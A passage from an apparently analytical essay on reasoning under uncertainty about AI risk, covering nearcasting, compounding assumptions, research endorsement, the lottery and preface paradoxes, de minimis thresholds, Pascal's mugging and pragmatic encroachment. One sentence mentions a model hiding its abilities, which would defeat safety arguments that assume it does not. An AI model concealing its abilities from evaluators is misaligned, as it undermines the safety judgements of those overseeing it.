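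The peak at 50% depends on the logistic curve, which nobody has measured. If half a solution to alignment is useless, the true curve is closer to a step function, and progress that stops well short of the step gains nothing. The formula also gives the value of a unit of progress rather than a year of work, and a year may produce more units on an easy problem than on a hard one. A factor of 25 leaves room for moderate errors like these, but 50% is only a rough target.

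### Convenient assumptions

People adopt some premises mainly to make a question easier to answer. In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, proposed a method he called nearcasting. A nearcaster assumes that transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change the world profoundly, arrives in a world much like today's, and asks what people should do about it. The name plays on the "nowcasts" of election analysts, who find it easier to estimate who would win if people voted today than who will win on election day.

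Karnofsky's own nearcast concerned an imaginary company, Magma, that could probably build, within a year, an AI able to automate scientific research. Magma would train the AI by trial and error, rewarding behaviour that people approved of. The company could also delay release by 6 to 24 months for safety without a careless rival overtaking it.

He did not expect things to go quite this way. If the world changes little until a year before transformative AI, the last stage has to be extremely fast, and he thought reality was likely to differ on this point. But the scenario was easy to picture in detail. He also thought that if transformative AI did come soon, people would have so little time to react that any thinking done beforehand would be especially valuable. They could also repeat the exercise every so often to see how their answers changed.

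Karnofsky's main reservation was that people may be bad at reasoning about hypothetical futures. There is little evidence on this. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), on the blog Astral Codex Ten, credits *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario by the AI Futures Project, with predicting the rapid rise of coding agents in early 2026. But this is one success, chosen by an admirer, and *AI 2027* was a forecast, whereas a nearcaster only assumes the setting. A nearcaster would certainly start from different assumptions today. Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that safety work used to be mostly theorising and now offers many concrete projects with clear goals.

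A nearcast assumes a world like today's, which is not the worst case, so it lacks the cryptographer's guarantee that a plan that works under the assumption will also work elsewhere. If Magma's plan needs a year of delay, it won't help a company whose rival is a month behind. Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* describes two paths that show how much depends on the assumption. On the "silent" path, AGI arrives while the main decision-making institutions are much as they are now, and preparing to automate safety research seems especially important. On the other path, AI has already greatly boosted the economy and become a much bigger political issue before anyone can build AGI, and governments may be struggling to keep up. A planner who assumes a world like today's has more or less assumed the silent path, and may favour work that suits it without arguing that this path is more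 likely.

Researchers often make smaller assumptions to keep a problem tractable. A researcher might study a single AI system because nobody yet knows how to analyse a thousand of them interacting. This is reasonable if the answer for one system is a step towards the answer for many, or if she says that her result covers only one. But interactions being hard to analyse is not evidence that they will be harmless.

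### Planning inside several improbable assumptions

Convenient assumptions are most tempting when the outlook is bad. By 2022 Yudkowsky thought humanity's chance of surviving AI was close to zero. In an essay that year he imagined someone with a clever plan who dismisses every objection on the grounds that if the objections are right, we are all dead anyway, so we may as well assume the plan works. Yudkowsky rejected this reasoning, which resembles the logistic argument for pessimists.

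One of his complaints was that people don't stop at one such assumption. Whenever they meet an unpleasant fact, they reason that they are doomed if it is true, so they may as well assume it isn't. They seldom count how many of these assumptions they have made, and soon they are planning for, and perhaps believing in, a world that almost certainly does not exist. He argued that if expected value ever justified staking everything on an improbable assumption, it would do so exactly once.

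The arithmetic supports him if the assumptions are independent. Suppose a plan is sure to save humanity if four claims are all true, and each has a probability of 20%. The plan has a 0.2⁴ = 0.16% chance of working, compared with 20% for a plan that needed only one of the claims. A dull project that raised humanity's chances by half a percentage point, whether or not the claims were true, would do about three times as much good.

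Assumptions are often correlated, though. For example, all four claims may be more likely if alignment turns out to be easy. If one has a probability of 20%, and each of the others has a probability of 70% given the ones before it, the probability that all four hold is 0.2 × 0.7³ = 6.9%. The plan then beats the dull project more than tenfold. "Exactly once" is therefore too strict, since a second improbable assumption lowers the plan's chances only a little if it is likely to hold whenever the first does. The planner needs to know how likely it is that all the assumptions hold together. Yudkowsky suspects that people rarely work this out, but this was his impression, and he had no data on how common the mistake is.

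Each added assumption increases the risk of error, even when it looks safe. According to *security mindset*, a reference entry on the LessWrong forum, a good argument that a system is secure uses as few assumptions as possible, each very certain. Five independent assumptions that are each 95% certain still leave a 23% chance that at least one is false.

Jeffrey Ladish replied to Yudkowsky in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* (2022). "Play to your outs" comes from the card game Magic: The Gathering, in which a player who is losing badly does best to plan for the unlikely draws that could still win. Ladish agrees that people should not assume something just because it is comfortable. But he expects any plan that averts extinction to need several things to go right, and he thinks it is legitimate to work on one of them even if the others will probably fail.

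A researcher can better tell a legitimate assumption from a merely comfortable one by asking whether she could do good by spending the same year on other work if the assumption were false. Suppose survival requires both a technical method and a treaty, and the treaty has a 10% chance of happening. Without the treaty, work on the method is worthless, but so is everything else a technical researcher might do. The low odds reduce the value of all her options equally, so they give her no reason to switch. They would count against a project that needed the treaty if other promising projects could succeed without it.

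Commenters on Ladish's post raised the more serious difficulty that nobody knows all the ways AI could turn out well, whereas a card player knows what is in the deck. A drastic plan that looks like the only hope may ruin other chances of success that its author never thought of. The plan assumes that nobody will find another way, but its author may never have stated this, so it could be missing from a list of the plan's assumptions.

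### Pursuing a theory without believing it

People usually accept a premise for a single plan or experiment, but a research programme can last for decades. The philosopher of science Larry Laudan distinguished between the theories scientists should accept, or treat as true, and those they should pursue. According to *Some Remarks on Laudan's Theory of Scientific Rationality* (von Eckardt, 1990), Laudan suggested that it is rational to pursue a research tradition if it is progressing faster than any of its rivals. A research tradition is a family of theories that share assumptions about what the world contains and how to study it, and it progresses as those theories get better at solving problems. Suppose an old tradition has solved 100 problems and solves two more each year, while a new one has solved ten and solves five more each year. A scientist can rely on the old tradition for her calculations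 and still spend her career on the new one.

Von Eckardt criticised this rule, focusing on a dispute over whether cognitive science was worth pursuing. An obvious problem is that a rate of progress leaves out the cost of that progress. Duerr and Fischer (2025), in *Rationally warranted promise*, instead compare an idea's likely benefits with its costs. Costs are hard to ignore with particle colliders, Fischer's example in *The Pursuitworthiness of Experiments*, because a decision to build one can affect a field's research for several decades. The rule also gives no guidance about a threat that nobody has begun to study, since there is no rate of progress to measure yet.

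In *Rational Endorsement*, Fleisher uses the term "endorsement" for the attitude of a researcher who pursues a theory she doubts. His invented example is Ellie, an entomologist who studies a brightly coloured moth from Madagascar. Most of her colleagues think the colours warn predators that the moth is poisonous. Ellie agrees that this is more likely, but she takes up a newer idea that hardly anyone is working on, that the moths use the colours to signal to one another. She gathers evidence for it and defends it in print for years, though outside work she admits that she doesn't believe it.

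A researcher who endorses a claim is disposed to assert it in her field, feels obliged to defend it, reasons from it, plans research around it and sticks with it through setbacks. She must also regard it as a live option, which means she does not know it to be false, and she must aim to advance the inquiry. Endorsement is therefore narrower than acceptance in Cohen's sense. An engineer who designs a bridge with Newton's laws accepts them but does not endorse them, because she knows they are not exactly true. A lawyer who accepts his client's innocence for the sake of the defence does not endorse it either, because he is not trying to advance research.

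A researcher can reasonably endorse a theory that she thinks is probably false. In *Pursuit and Inquisitive Reasons*, Fleisher (2022) points to features that make a theory worth pursuing without being evidence for it, such as being testable or suggesting new experiments. Ellie endorsed her theory because few others were working on it. But Fleisher does not count everything that helps research as a reason to endorse a theory. If endorsing a theory meant working near a good sandwich shop, and eating well helped scientists think, that would still not be a reason to endorse it, because no science's standards allow such a reason.

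In *A Defense of Endorsement*, Fleisher gives the real example of Barry Marshall and Robin Warren, who pursued the theory that bacteria cause stomach ulcers against their profession's consensus and turned out to be right. Their case shows that pursuing an unpopular theory can succeed, but it is a weaker example of pursuing one without believing it, since Marshall was confident enough to drink a culture of the bacteria.

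An alignment researcher could likewise spend her career on a threat model she thinks is 20% likely to be right, without having to deny any of the others. But her endorsement of that model should guide only her research. Fleisher says that people should follow their beliefs and credences when they bet, build things or advise governments.

Critics object that people who assert what they don't believe are insincere. Fleisher replies that researchers make two kinds of assertion. When they report a result, they expect their audience to believe them. When they defend an answer to a disputed question, they expect debate, and since everyone in the field knows this, nobody takes them to be expressing more than endorsement. Sarıhan (2022), in *Problems with Publishing Philosophical Claims We Don't Believe*, thinks that an author's disbelief is irrelevant only if it has nothing to do with the particular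 claim, such as a general doubt that philosophers can settle anything. Often authors have specific doubts, which readers would want to know about. Buckwalter, in *The Belief Norm of Academic Publishing*, argues that a norm requiring researchers to believe certain claims they publish benefits research overall, despite some drawbacks.

Fleisher concedes that an assertion may reach people it wasn't meant for, but thinks the benefits of debate outweigh occasional confusion. This seems doubtful for AI risk, where the unintended audience includes journalists and officials who may act on what they read. A researcher can avoid most of the confusion by writing "I put this at 20%, and here is the best case for it". She can still argue for the claim as hard as she likes, and her colleagues can still dispute it.

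## Many unlikely risks taken together, and whether any is small enough to ignore

A researcher who spends her career on one threat model leaves out all the others, and she may have a good reason for leaving out each one. Suppose her plan omits ten threat models and she gives each a 5% chance of being real. Her plan may depend on none of the ten being real, and she can be much less confident of that than she is that any particular one is not real.

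### Ten threats at 5% each

If ten threats are independent and each has a 5% chance of being real, the chance that at least one is real is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

If ten threats each have a 5% chance of being real but are not independent, the chance that at least one is real could be anything from 5% to 50%. It is 5% if either all ten are real or none is. It is 50% if no two can both be real, as with ten rival accounts of which disaster will come first. Most lists probably fall in between, because threats share causes. Suppose there is a 20% chance that alignment is hard and an 80% chance that it is easy. If it is hard, each threat has a 20% chance of being real, and if it is easy, each has a 1.25% chance. Each threat still has a 5% chance overall, since 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.0125 = 0.05. If the threats are independent within each case, the chance that at least one is real is about 27%.

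The expected number of real threats is 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 however they overlap, so a lower chance that any are real means that more of them are real, on average, when any are. If the ten threats are either all real or all not, there is a 95% chance of facing none and a 5% chance of facing all ten.

### The lottery and the preface

Philosophers have argued about this problem since the 1960s, mostly through two paradoxes. Henry Kyburg's lottery paradox (1961) can be illustrated with a fair lottery that has 1,000 tickets and one winner. Each ticket has a 99.9% chance of losing, which seems enough to justify believing that it will lose. Someone who believes this of every ticket, and believes whatever follows from their beliefs, must believe that no ticket will win, even though they know that one will.

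David Makinson published the preface paradox in 1965. Dellsén, in *Deductive Cogency, Understanding, and Acceptance*, illustrates it with a historian who has written a long book on European emigration to North America. She has good grounds for every claim in it, but she would be foolish to think that such a long book contains no mistakes, and many authors admit as much in their prefaces. Yet her claims together imply that all of them are true. David Christensen showed how strange it would be for her to believe this. If she also believed that anyone who writes a flawless book will win a lucrative prize, and that she would spend the money on a sports car, she should expect to be driving one soon.

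A list of omitted risks resembles the preface more than the lottery. In the lottery, the evidence is purely statistical and the same for every ticket, and philosophers dispute whether such evidence can justify a belief at all. A planner usually has a separate argument against each threat, as the historian has separate evidence for each claim. The planner is in a slightly better position than the historian, who can be almost sure that she has made a mistake. If ten independent threats each have a 5% chance of being real, it is still more likely than not that none is, and this holds for lists of up to thirteen. But the sports car example has a counterpart for the planner, because if none of the ten threats is real, her laboratory needs no emergency plan for any of them and can spend the money on something else.

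Under Cohen's rule, someone who accepts several claims must also accept whatever she recognises as following from them. So if the planner accepts, for a single task, that each of the ten threats is absent, she must also accept that none is real, although she gives that only a 60% chance. Dellsén points out that because Cohen applied this rule in every context, he could not let the historian admit in her preface that her book contains mistakes.

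### Ways out and what they cost

The planner could accept each premise only for a particular task. One team tests whether a model is honest, on the premise that nobody has tampered with its training data. Another team looks for tampering, on the premise that the model it uses to search the data is honest. Neither team reasons from both premises, so nobody has accepted both. But whoever decides whether to release the model relies on every team's results, and therefore on every team's premises, so they have to go back to probabilities. If ten teams each rely on a different premise, and each premise is independently 95% likely to be true, there is about a 40% chance that at least one result depends on a false premise.

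The planner could instead accept all ten premises for the same task and refuse to combine them. But premises are useful largely because they can be combined. Dellsén observes that it would be outrageous for an author, shown that her claims together entail something absurd, to reply that she is not committed to what they entail. A planner who refuses to combine her premises could give this reply to any criticism that relied on two of them together.

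Moss (2019), in *Full Belief and Loose Speech*, offers a gentler solution, on which plain statements are usually loose talk about probability, just as "it's three o'clock" is loose talk about the time. Someone who thinks there are 300 people in a cinema can see one more come in and still think there are 300 without contradiction, because they mean about 300. Similarly, "this threat is absent" may mean only that the threat is very unlikely, so ten such statements are consistent with a fair chance that one of the threats is real. This lets Moss keep closure, provided that everyone sticks to one standard of precision. Moss repeats a joke about a museum curator who says that a dinosaur skeleton is 75 million and 32 years old, because it was 75 million years old when he started work there 32 years ago. The curator adds an exact figure to a loose one. A planner who speaks loosely likewise has to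 switch to exact figures before she adds anything up.

Dellsén's own solution is to require closure only when people are trying to understand something. When the historian explains why so many early emigrants were Irish, she has to be willing to use her claims about emigration together. Her admission in the preface explains nothing about emigration, so it can contradict those claims without harm. For practical decisions, Dellsén thinks people should take only logical truths for granted and otherwise rely on their degrees of confidence. You might sensibly choose a seafood restaurant on the off chance that it serves clams, without believing or accepting that it does.

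On this view, a researcher can assume away nine threats while she explains how the tenth would work, but a planner dividing a budget has to assign a probability to each of the ten. This avoids the paradox, but only by giving up the time and attention that Bratman thought acceptance saves. It also makes it hard to explain threats that interact. Physicists use quantum mechanics to explain atoms and general relativity to explain black holes, although the two theories are incompatible, and they have trouble only with phenomena that involve both. Two researchers who had each assumed away the other's threat would have similar trouble explaining a disaster that combined the two.

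Finally, the planner could keep her ten premises for everyday work but reserve some effort in case one of them is false. Suppose each threat would do 100 units of harm if it were real, and the harms add up. The expected harm is then 0.5 × 100 = 50 units, and eliminating one threat would reduce it by 5 units. A general measure, such as being able to shut a model down quickly, would achieve the same reduction if it cut the harm from every threat by only a tenth. But a general measure may fail against a threat that nobody has studied, and the money for it has to come from work on better-understood threats.

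For planning, it seems best to limit premises to particular tasks and keep something in reserve. Each team can then keep its work simple, and the laboratory has some protection if the combined result is wrong. The person who decides on the release still has to calculate the combined risk.

### The case for ignoring tiny probabilities

The arithmetic would be easier if some risks were so unlikely that a planner could treat their probability as zero. Risk analysts call such a risk *de minimis*. Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020), in *Against the De Minimis Principle*, distinguish ignoring a risk in this way from tolerating it. A patient who takes a medicine despite a high risk of side effects tolerates that risk after weighing it against the benefits, whereas a planner who treats a risk as *de minimis* does not weigh it at all.

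The best-known argument for ignoring tiny probabilities is a story called Pascal's mugging, which Nick Bostrom published in 2009. A stranger asks Pascal for money and promises to use magic to give him a thousand quadrillion happy days in the Seventh Dimension. Pascal is almost certain that the stranger is lying. But if he gives the promise even a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of being true, it is worth 1,000 happy days on average, and he should pay if he wants to maximise expected value. If he still refuses, the stranger can promise more days.

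Most people think Pascal should keep his money. Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested treating very small probabilities as zero in the eighteenth century, and later writers proposed thresholds. *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen 2022) collects these. Buffon chose 1 in 10,000, the chance that a 56-year-old man would die on a given day, because reasonable people ignore that possibility. Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768 for a similar reason. Bradley Monton (2019) chose about 1 in 2 quadrillion, roughly the chance of getting 50 tails in a row with a fair coin, though he thinks reasonable people can choose different figures. Monton argues that people ought to ignore probabilities below their threshold, while Nicholas Smith argued in 2014 only that they may.

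The opposing view is fanaticism, which Hayden Wilkinson has defended. A fanatic thinks that for any certain benefit, and any probability above zero, however tiny, there is some benefit so good that having that probability of getting it would be better. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) calls nearly the same view recklessness and shows that it is hard to avoid. In its example, someone on their deathbed has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9%, then for one that gives 100 years with a probability of 0.999², and so on. Each swap multiplies the years by ten and reduces the probability by only 0.1%, so each looks like a good deal. The person dies that night after making 50,000 swaps, which left less than one chance in 10²¹ of living 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years.

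Anyone who thinks the last ticket is worse than the first must either reject at least one swap or deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Beckstead and Thomas call a theory "timid" if it rejects a swap however much the prize grows. Ignoring probabilities below a threshold is one way to be timid. With Monton's threshold, the ticket becomes worthless after about 35,200 swaps, though the ticket just before it was worth more than all the earlier ones.

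Timid and reckless theories both have strange consequences. If a timid theory sets an upper limit on how much value there can be, the importance of helping people on Earth may depend on how well things went long ago in remote galaxies. A reckless theory makes any chance of an infinite benefit better than any finite benefit. Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* concludes from this that fanatics should in practice do nothing but look for tiny chances of infinite value. Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise rule for ignoring small probabilities leads either to verdicts much like the fanatic's or to circular preferences.

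### Problems with a threshold

Even someone who thinks Pascal should refuse to pay the mugger may doubt that a probability threshold helps manage risks. Martin Peterson asked why anyone should ignore a lifetime risk of one in a million but not one that is very slightly larger. He concluded that the threshold must be vague. That is reasonable enough, since people manage to use vague words like "tall", and the threshold's other problems are more serious.

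Small risks add up, as the ten threats do. Suppose a chemical gives each person exposed to it a one-in-a-million chance of dying. In a town of 1,000 people, the chance that it kills anyone is about 0.1%, and the town council might ignore that. But if 10,000 such towns do the same, the chemical will kill about ten people. Lundgren and Stefánsson argue that because a death that is certain to happen is not negligible, any threshold would have to apply to the whole population over time and account for other chemicals that people will introduce later. A threshold is supposed to save effort, but applying this one would require information about the future that no regulator can have.

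Two other risk researchers, Aven and Seif, replied that the principle is useful in practice. *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?* (Stefánsson and Lundgren, 2022) responded to them. A planner can answer part of the objection by limiting the total risk she ignores. If she drops 100 risks of at most one in a million each, the chance that any of them is real is at most 1 in 10,000, however they overlap. But she can limit only her own list, and other planners may be dropping different risks.

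Ignoring risks below a threshold can also make people indifferent between options when they should not be. Lundgren and Stefánsson imagine two playground paints that are alike except that one could give cancer to children with a very rare condition. An analyst who ignores that risk has to rank the paints equally, although the safe one is never worse and might be better. She could use tiny risks to break ties, but Kosonen shows that this fails in more complicated cases, where the rule ranks one option below another even though it is never worse. Martin Smith (not Nicholas Smith) would ignore risks that are sufficiently abnormal rather than sufficiently improbable. Lundgren and Stefánsson (2023) reject this version too, in *Can the Normic de minimis Expected Utility Theory save the de minimis Principle?* The paint example also seems to be a problem for it, if a visit from a child with the condition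 would be abnormal enough to ignore.

The worst problem for a list of threat models is that describing a risk more finely can push it below any threshold. Suppose there is a 1% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe in the next 100 years, and that every day is equally likely. The chance on any particular day is then about one in 3.7 million. A planner who ignores everything below one in a million could go through the century day by day and ignore the whole risk. She could get the same result by dividing a threat model by the company that built the system, the country it was in and the weapon it used.

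One repair, known as tail discounting, ranks the possible outcomes from worst to best and ignores only the extremes at each end. Dividing an outcome more finely does not change its place in the ranking, so it can no longer be ignored just because it has been split into less likely parts. Kosonen notes that this rule would probably not allow us to ignore human extinction in the near future, however unlikely it was, since there is a fair chance of an even worse future, such as one full of suffering. But people who follow the rule can end up paying for something they could have kept for free.

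The same thing can happen to someone who ignores whatever they know to be false, instead of using a numerical threshold. In Kosonen's example, you hold a lottery ticket that pays a modest prize if you guess at least five of seven numbers. Another ticket pays a huge prize, but only for all seven, and you know that it will lose. If you find out that you have five numbers right, you will no longer know that the other ticket will lose, and you will want to swap. Today you think that swap would be a mistake, so you pay to prevent it. A laboratory that says it knows a threat is absent could be in the same position if a surprising test result would change its mind.

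### When the analysis may be wrong

A risk that somebody has calculated to be tiny may not be tiny at all. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that when a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a million, this is only the chance if the report's argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

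Suppose there is a 1% chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1% chance of catastrophe if it is. The total probability of catastrophe is then 0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0001, or about one in ten thousand. This is about a hundred times the report's figure of one in a million, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

A 1% chance of a serious flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals, and many flawed papers escape retraction. Hospital staff give the wrong dose of a drug about 1–2% of the time. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7.

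The probability of a catastrophe if the argument is flawed is harder to estimate. Before physicists opened a particle collider at Brookhaven in New York, some people feared that it might produce "strange matter" that would consume the Earth. An influential analysis put the risk below two in a billion per year. The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a gap in the safety argument. It relied partly on the fact that the Earth and the stars we can see have survived similar natural collisions, but anyone alive to ask the question would find that their planet had survived, however dangerous such collisions were. When Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this, they put the risk below one in a trillion, so the flaw in the argument did not mean that the danger was greater.

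Some critics object that this reasoning would prohibit everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that nobody can think of a way for a dropped pencil to do this, so holding on to it seems just as likely to be disastrous, and the two risks cancel out. That answer is less reassuring about AI, because a threat model describes how the disaster could happen.

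A second argument for safety can bring the estimated risk back down if it is independent of the first. Suppose each argument has a 1% chance of being flawed. The chance that both are flawed is then 1 in 10,000, and if a catastrophe would have a 1% chance of happening when both are flawed, the total risk falls to about two in a million. Two arguments that both assume a model isn't hiding its abilities are not independent, because the same deception would defeat both.

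The correction makes little difference to larger risks. With the same figures, an estimate of 5% becomes 4.96%, so the planner with ten threats doesn't need to revise her list. But it matters a great deal to anyone who wants to ignore risks below a threshold. If a flawed argument would mean a 1% chance of catastrophe, the planner would need to be more than 99.99% sure that her argument was sound before she could put the risk below one in a million.

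### Whether any AI threats are small enough

Hardly anyone who worries about AI gives probabilities as small as those in Pascal's mugging. Kosonen quotes Toby Ord's 2020 estimate of a 1 in 10 chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI within 100 years. She also quotes Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, who think that even a very conservative estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe as bad as human extinction would be at least 1 in 1,000. Both figures are above even Buffon's threshold, while Ord's figure for asteroids and comets, one in a million, is below it. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) sets Pascal's mugging aside as irrelevant to AI because the probabilities people claim are "very far from tiny".

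That is right about AI as a whole, but a single threat model accounts for only part of the total. If 100 mutually exclusive threat models share Ord's 1 in 10 equally, each has a probability of 1 in 1,000. If they share the conservative 1 in 1,000, each has a probability of 1 in 100,000, which is below Buffon's threshold for ignoring a risk but above Condorcet's. Each of Shlegeris's hundred far-fetched scenarios, such as the terrorist who labels training data, might be about this unlikely. A planner who ignored them one at a time would repeat the town councils' mistake.

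Some people who dismiss AI takeover may really believe its probability is below one in a million. A planner who is unsure whom to believe cannot assign a probability that low. If she gives even a 1% chance to the view that the true probability is 10%, hers must be at least 0.01 × 0.10 = 0.1%.

Further study may not settle the matter. Ben Garfinkel, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, noticed that people who study existential risks worry most about the ones that are hardest to analyse. Climate scientists can rule out some of the worst possibilities because they have tested models and records of past changes in temperature. People who study misaligned AI have had to rely much more on analogies and abstract arguments. Garfinkel suspects that a clearer view would probably make people less worried about AI, but he doesn't see how anyone could become very confident that the risk is small.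 Researchers have run many more experiments on AI models since then, but good results from today's models are weak evidence about much more capable ones.

So the debate about tiny probabilities applies to few of the AI threat models that people seriously dispute, and mainly to very specific scenarios that belong in a larger group. It matters more for what one person can achieve. On figures Kosonen uses, a $10,000 donation to AI safety would reduce the chance of human extinction by about 1 in 10 billion. A donor would ignore a reduction that small under Buffon's threshold but not under Monton's.

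Kosonen warns that people who ignore their own small chances of helping may together allow a disaster they could have prevented. She imagines an asteroid heading for the Earth and a large number of defence systems, each with a tiny chance of hitting it. If all the operators fire, one will almost certainly hit it, but if each ignores her tiny chance, nobody fires. Kokotajlo (2018), in *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities*, adds that it is hard to find a rule that dismisses work on preventing extinction because it is unlikely to succeed without also dismissing voting, safer nuclear reactors and seatbelts.

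## Whether high stakes change what one may believe

Few disputed AI threats are improbable enough to ignore outright, so a planner usually has to decide task by task whether to assume a threat is absent. The researcher who put the chance of hidden abilities at 10% assumed for her experiment that there were none, but she did not assume this when advising on the release, where a mistake could be disastrous. If Bratman is right that acceptance varies with context, the stakes changed only what she should accept. Some philosophers go further and defend pragmatic encroachment, the view that whether a person knows something or may justifiably believe it depends on practical stakes as well as evidence.

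### Two trips to the bank

*Rational Stability under Pragmatic Encroachment* (Schroeder, 2017) retells the best-known examples, which come from the philosopher Jason Stanley. Hannah and her wife Sarah are driving home on a Friday afternoon and plan to deposit their wages, but the queue at the bank is long. Hannah remembers that the bank was open on a Saturday morning a few weeks ago, so she says they can come back tomorrow. In the first version, they have no bills coming up. In the second, their mortgage payment is due on Sunday, their account is nearly empty, and they could lose the house. In both versions, the bank will in fact be open on Saturday.

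Many people feel that Hannah may believe this in the first version but not in the second. Her memory is equally good in both, and a mortgage payment is not evidence about opening hours, so the difference seems to be how bad it would be for her to be wrong.

The feeling is weak evidence. Locke, a present-day epistemologist, notes that experiments have given mixed results on whether people are less willing to say that someone "knows" when more is at stake. Fantl and McGrath, in *On Pragmatic Encroachment in Epistemology*, offer an argument that does not rely on the feeling.

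### Fantl and McGrath's argument

The argument has three premises:

1. If you know that p, it is rational for you to act as if p.
2. You can know that p even though your justification for it could be better.
3. Higher stakes can make it irrational to act as if p while your evidence stays the same.

Acting as if p means doing whatever would be rational on the assumption that p. If Hannah assumes that the bank will be open tomorrow, she should drive home. When little depends on the deposit, her memory is a good enough reason to do so, and she can know that the bank will be open. When the house depends on the deposit, driving home is reckless. The first premise then implies that she does not know the bank will be open, even though her memory is the same. So two people with the same evidence can differ in what they know because one has more to lose.

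In support of the first premise, Fantl and McGrath note that people defend their actions by citing what they know. Someone who drives home the night before Thanksgiving without stopping for yams might tell a spouse, "I know we have them at home." This is a good defence only if knowing that there are yams makes it rational to act as if there are. They also argue that if you know there are yams at home, and know that driving straight home is best if there are, you can work out that driving straight home is best. It would be odd if you knew which action was best but were irrational in taking it.

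Extreme bets are the main difficulty for this premise. Locke's example is Liz, who believes she was born in England and is offered a bet on it. If she could lose enough, she would be foolish to accept, but it is hard to believe that she therefore doesn't know where she was born. Ichikawa replies that the example assumes that being born in England would be a good enough reason to take the bet. The reply is not very convincing, since anyone who was born in England is sure to win.

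A critic could instead reject the second premise and hold that only certainty counts as knowledge. Stakes would then make no difference, because someone who is certain can rationally accept any bet. But people would know almost nothing, not even what day of the week it is. In *Pragmatic Encroachment*, Fantl and McGrath (2012) mention that the philosopher John Hawthorne would not bet at any odds even on the law of noncontradiction, the principle that a statement and its denial can't both be true. In *Clarifying Pragmatic Encroachment*, a later reply to critics, Fantl and McGrath (2019) say they would gladly give up the idea that knowledge depends on stakes if someone could defend the certainty requirement, but they know of no adequate defence and so accept the idea "reluctantly".

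The usual doubt about the third premise is that a change in stakes may bring new evidence. A stranger who bets a fortune against your life that you are wrong about the capital of France probably knows something you don't. But many changes in stakes bring no such evidence. In one of Fantl and McGrath's examples, a driver learns that the police are about to start ticketing illegally parked cars on a quiet country street. The news gives the driver more reason to go and look at the car, but no information about where it is.

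Charity Anderson and John Hawthorne object that the argument seems to imply that someone can gain knowledge just because checking becomes expensive. Suppose a train passenger doesn't know whether the train stops at Foxboro, and an attendant announces that answering a question will cost $500. It may now be best to board without asking. Fantl and McGrath reply that the passenger still doesn't know that the train stops there, because boarding can be the best choice even if the passenger can't rely on the train's stopping at Foxboro. They admit that other cases are harder for them. If the passenger has an important interview in Foxboro and then hears that it is cancelled, their view may imply that the passenger now knows where the train goes. They reply that everyone has to accept some surprising changes in knowledge. Someone who knows that a politician is honest may lose that knowledge when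 damaging emails appear and regain it on learning that the emails are forgeries, even if returning to full confidence so quickly feels wrong.

### A test for premises

The first premise suggests a test that planners can use whatever their view of knowledge. Fantl and McGrath note that if the rational act is the one with the highest expected value, then the act that is best assuming something you know must also be best in fact. By the corresponding rule for planning, you may take a threat's absence as a premise only if the option that is best given that absence is also best overall.

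Suppose a safety check costs 2 units and would fully prevent a loss of 1,000 if the threat is real. If the threat is absent, skipping the check is best, because it saves 2 units. For a planner with credence *c* in the threat, skipping has an expected loss of 1,000*c*. Skipping is therefore best overall only if

1,000*c* < 2, or *c* < 0.2%

In general, if a check costs *C* and fully prevents a loss of *L*, the planner may take it as a premise that the threat is absent only if her credence in the threat is below *C*/*L*.

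A researcher with a 1% credence in the threat may well believe that it is unreal. But she would lose 10 units on average by skipping the check, five times as much as she would use up by running it, so she fails the test. If the possible loss were 100 units instead of 1,000, the limit would be 2% and she would pass. If someone automated the check so that it used up only 0.05 units, the limit would fall to 0.005%. It makes sense that an easier check would give her less reason to do without one, but it would be strange if it could also take away her knowledge, as Anderson and Hawthorne complain.

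The test has to cover every available option. Suppose there is also a quick check that costs 0.5 units and prevents 80% of the loss. A planner with a credence of 0.1% in the threat would lose 1 unit on average by skipping both checks and 2 by running the full one. If those were her only options, she would take it as a premise that the threat is absent. But with the quick check she would lose only 0.7 units on average, 0.5 for the check itself and 0.2 from the loss it fails to prevent. With this option available, she would pass the test only if her credence were below 0.0625%.

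Premises can also be acceptable individually but not together. A 2-unit check is not worth running to prevent 1 unit of expected loss from a single threat with a probability of 0.1%, but it is worth running if it would stop ten such threats and so prevent 10 units of expected loss.

Taken literally, the test is too strict when two options are almost equally good. Weatherson (2024), in *Belief*, describes David, who is choosing between two cans of chickpeas, each with the same tiny chance of being past its date. Suppose we change the example so that the second can is slightly easier to reach, which makes it slightly the better choice. If David assumes that the first can is in date, the first may become the better choice, so under the test he may not assume it. Weatherson answers that David only wants to know which can to take, and doesn't need to ask which choice has the highest expected value.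 A planner can deal with near-ties by working out how much she would lose by relying on the premise. If her credence in the threat is 0.21%, she loses 2.1 units on average by skipping the 2-unit check, so she fails the test by only 0.1 units.

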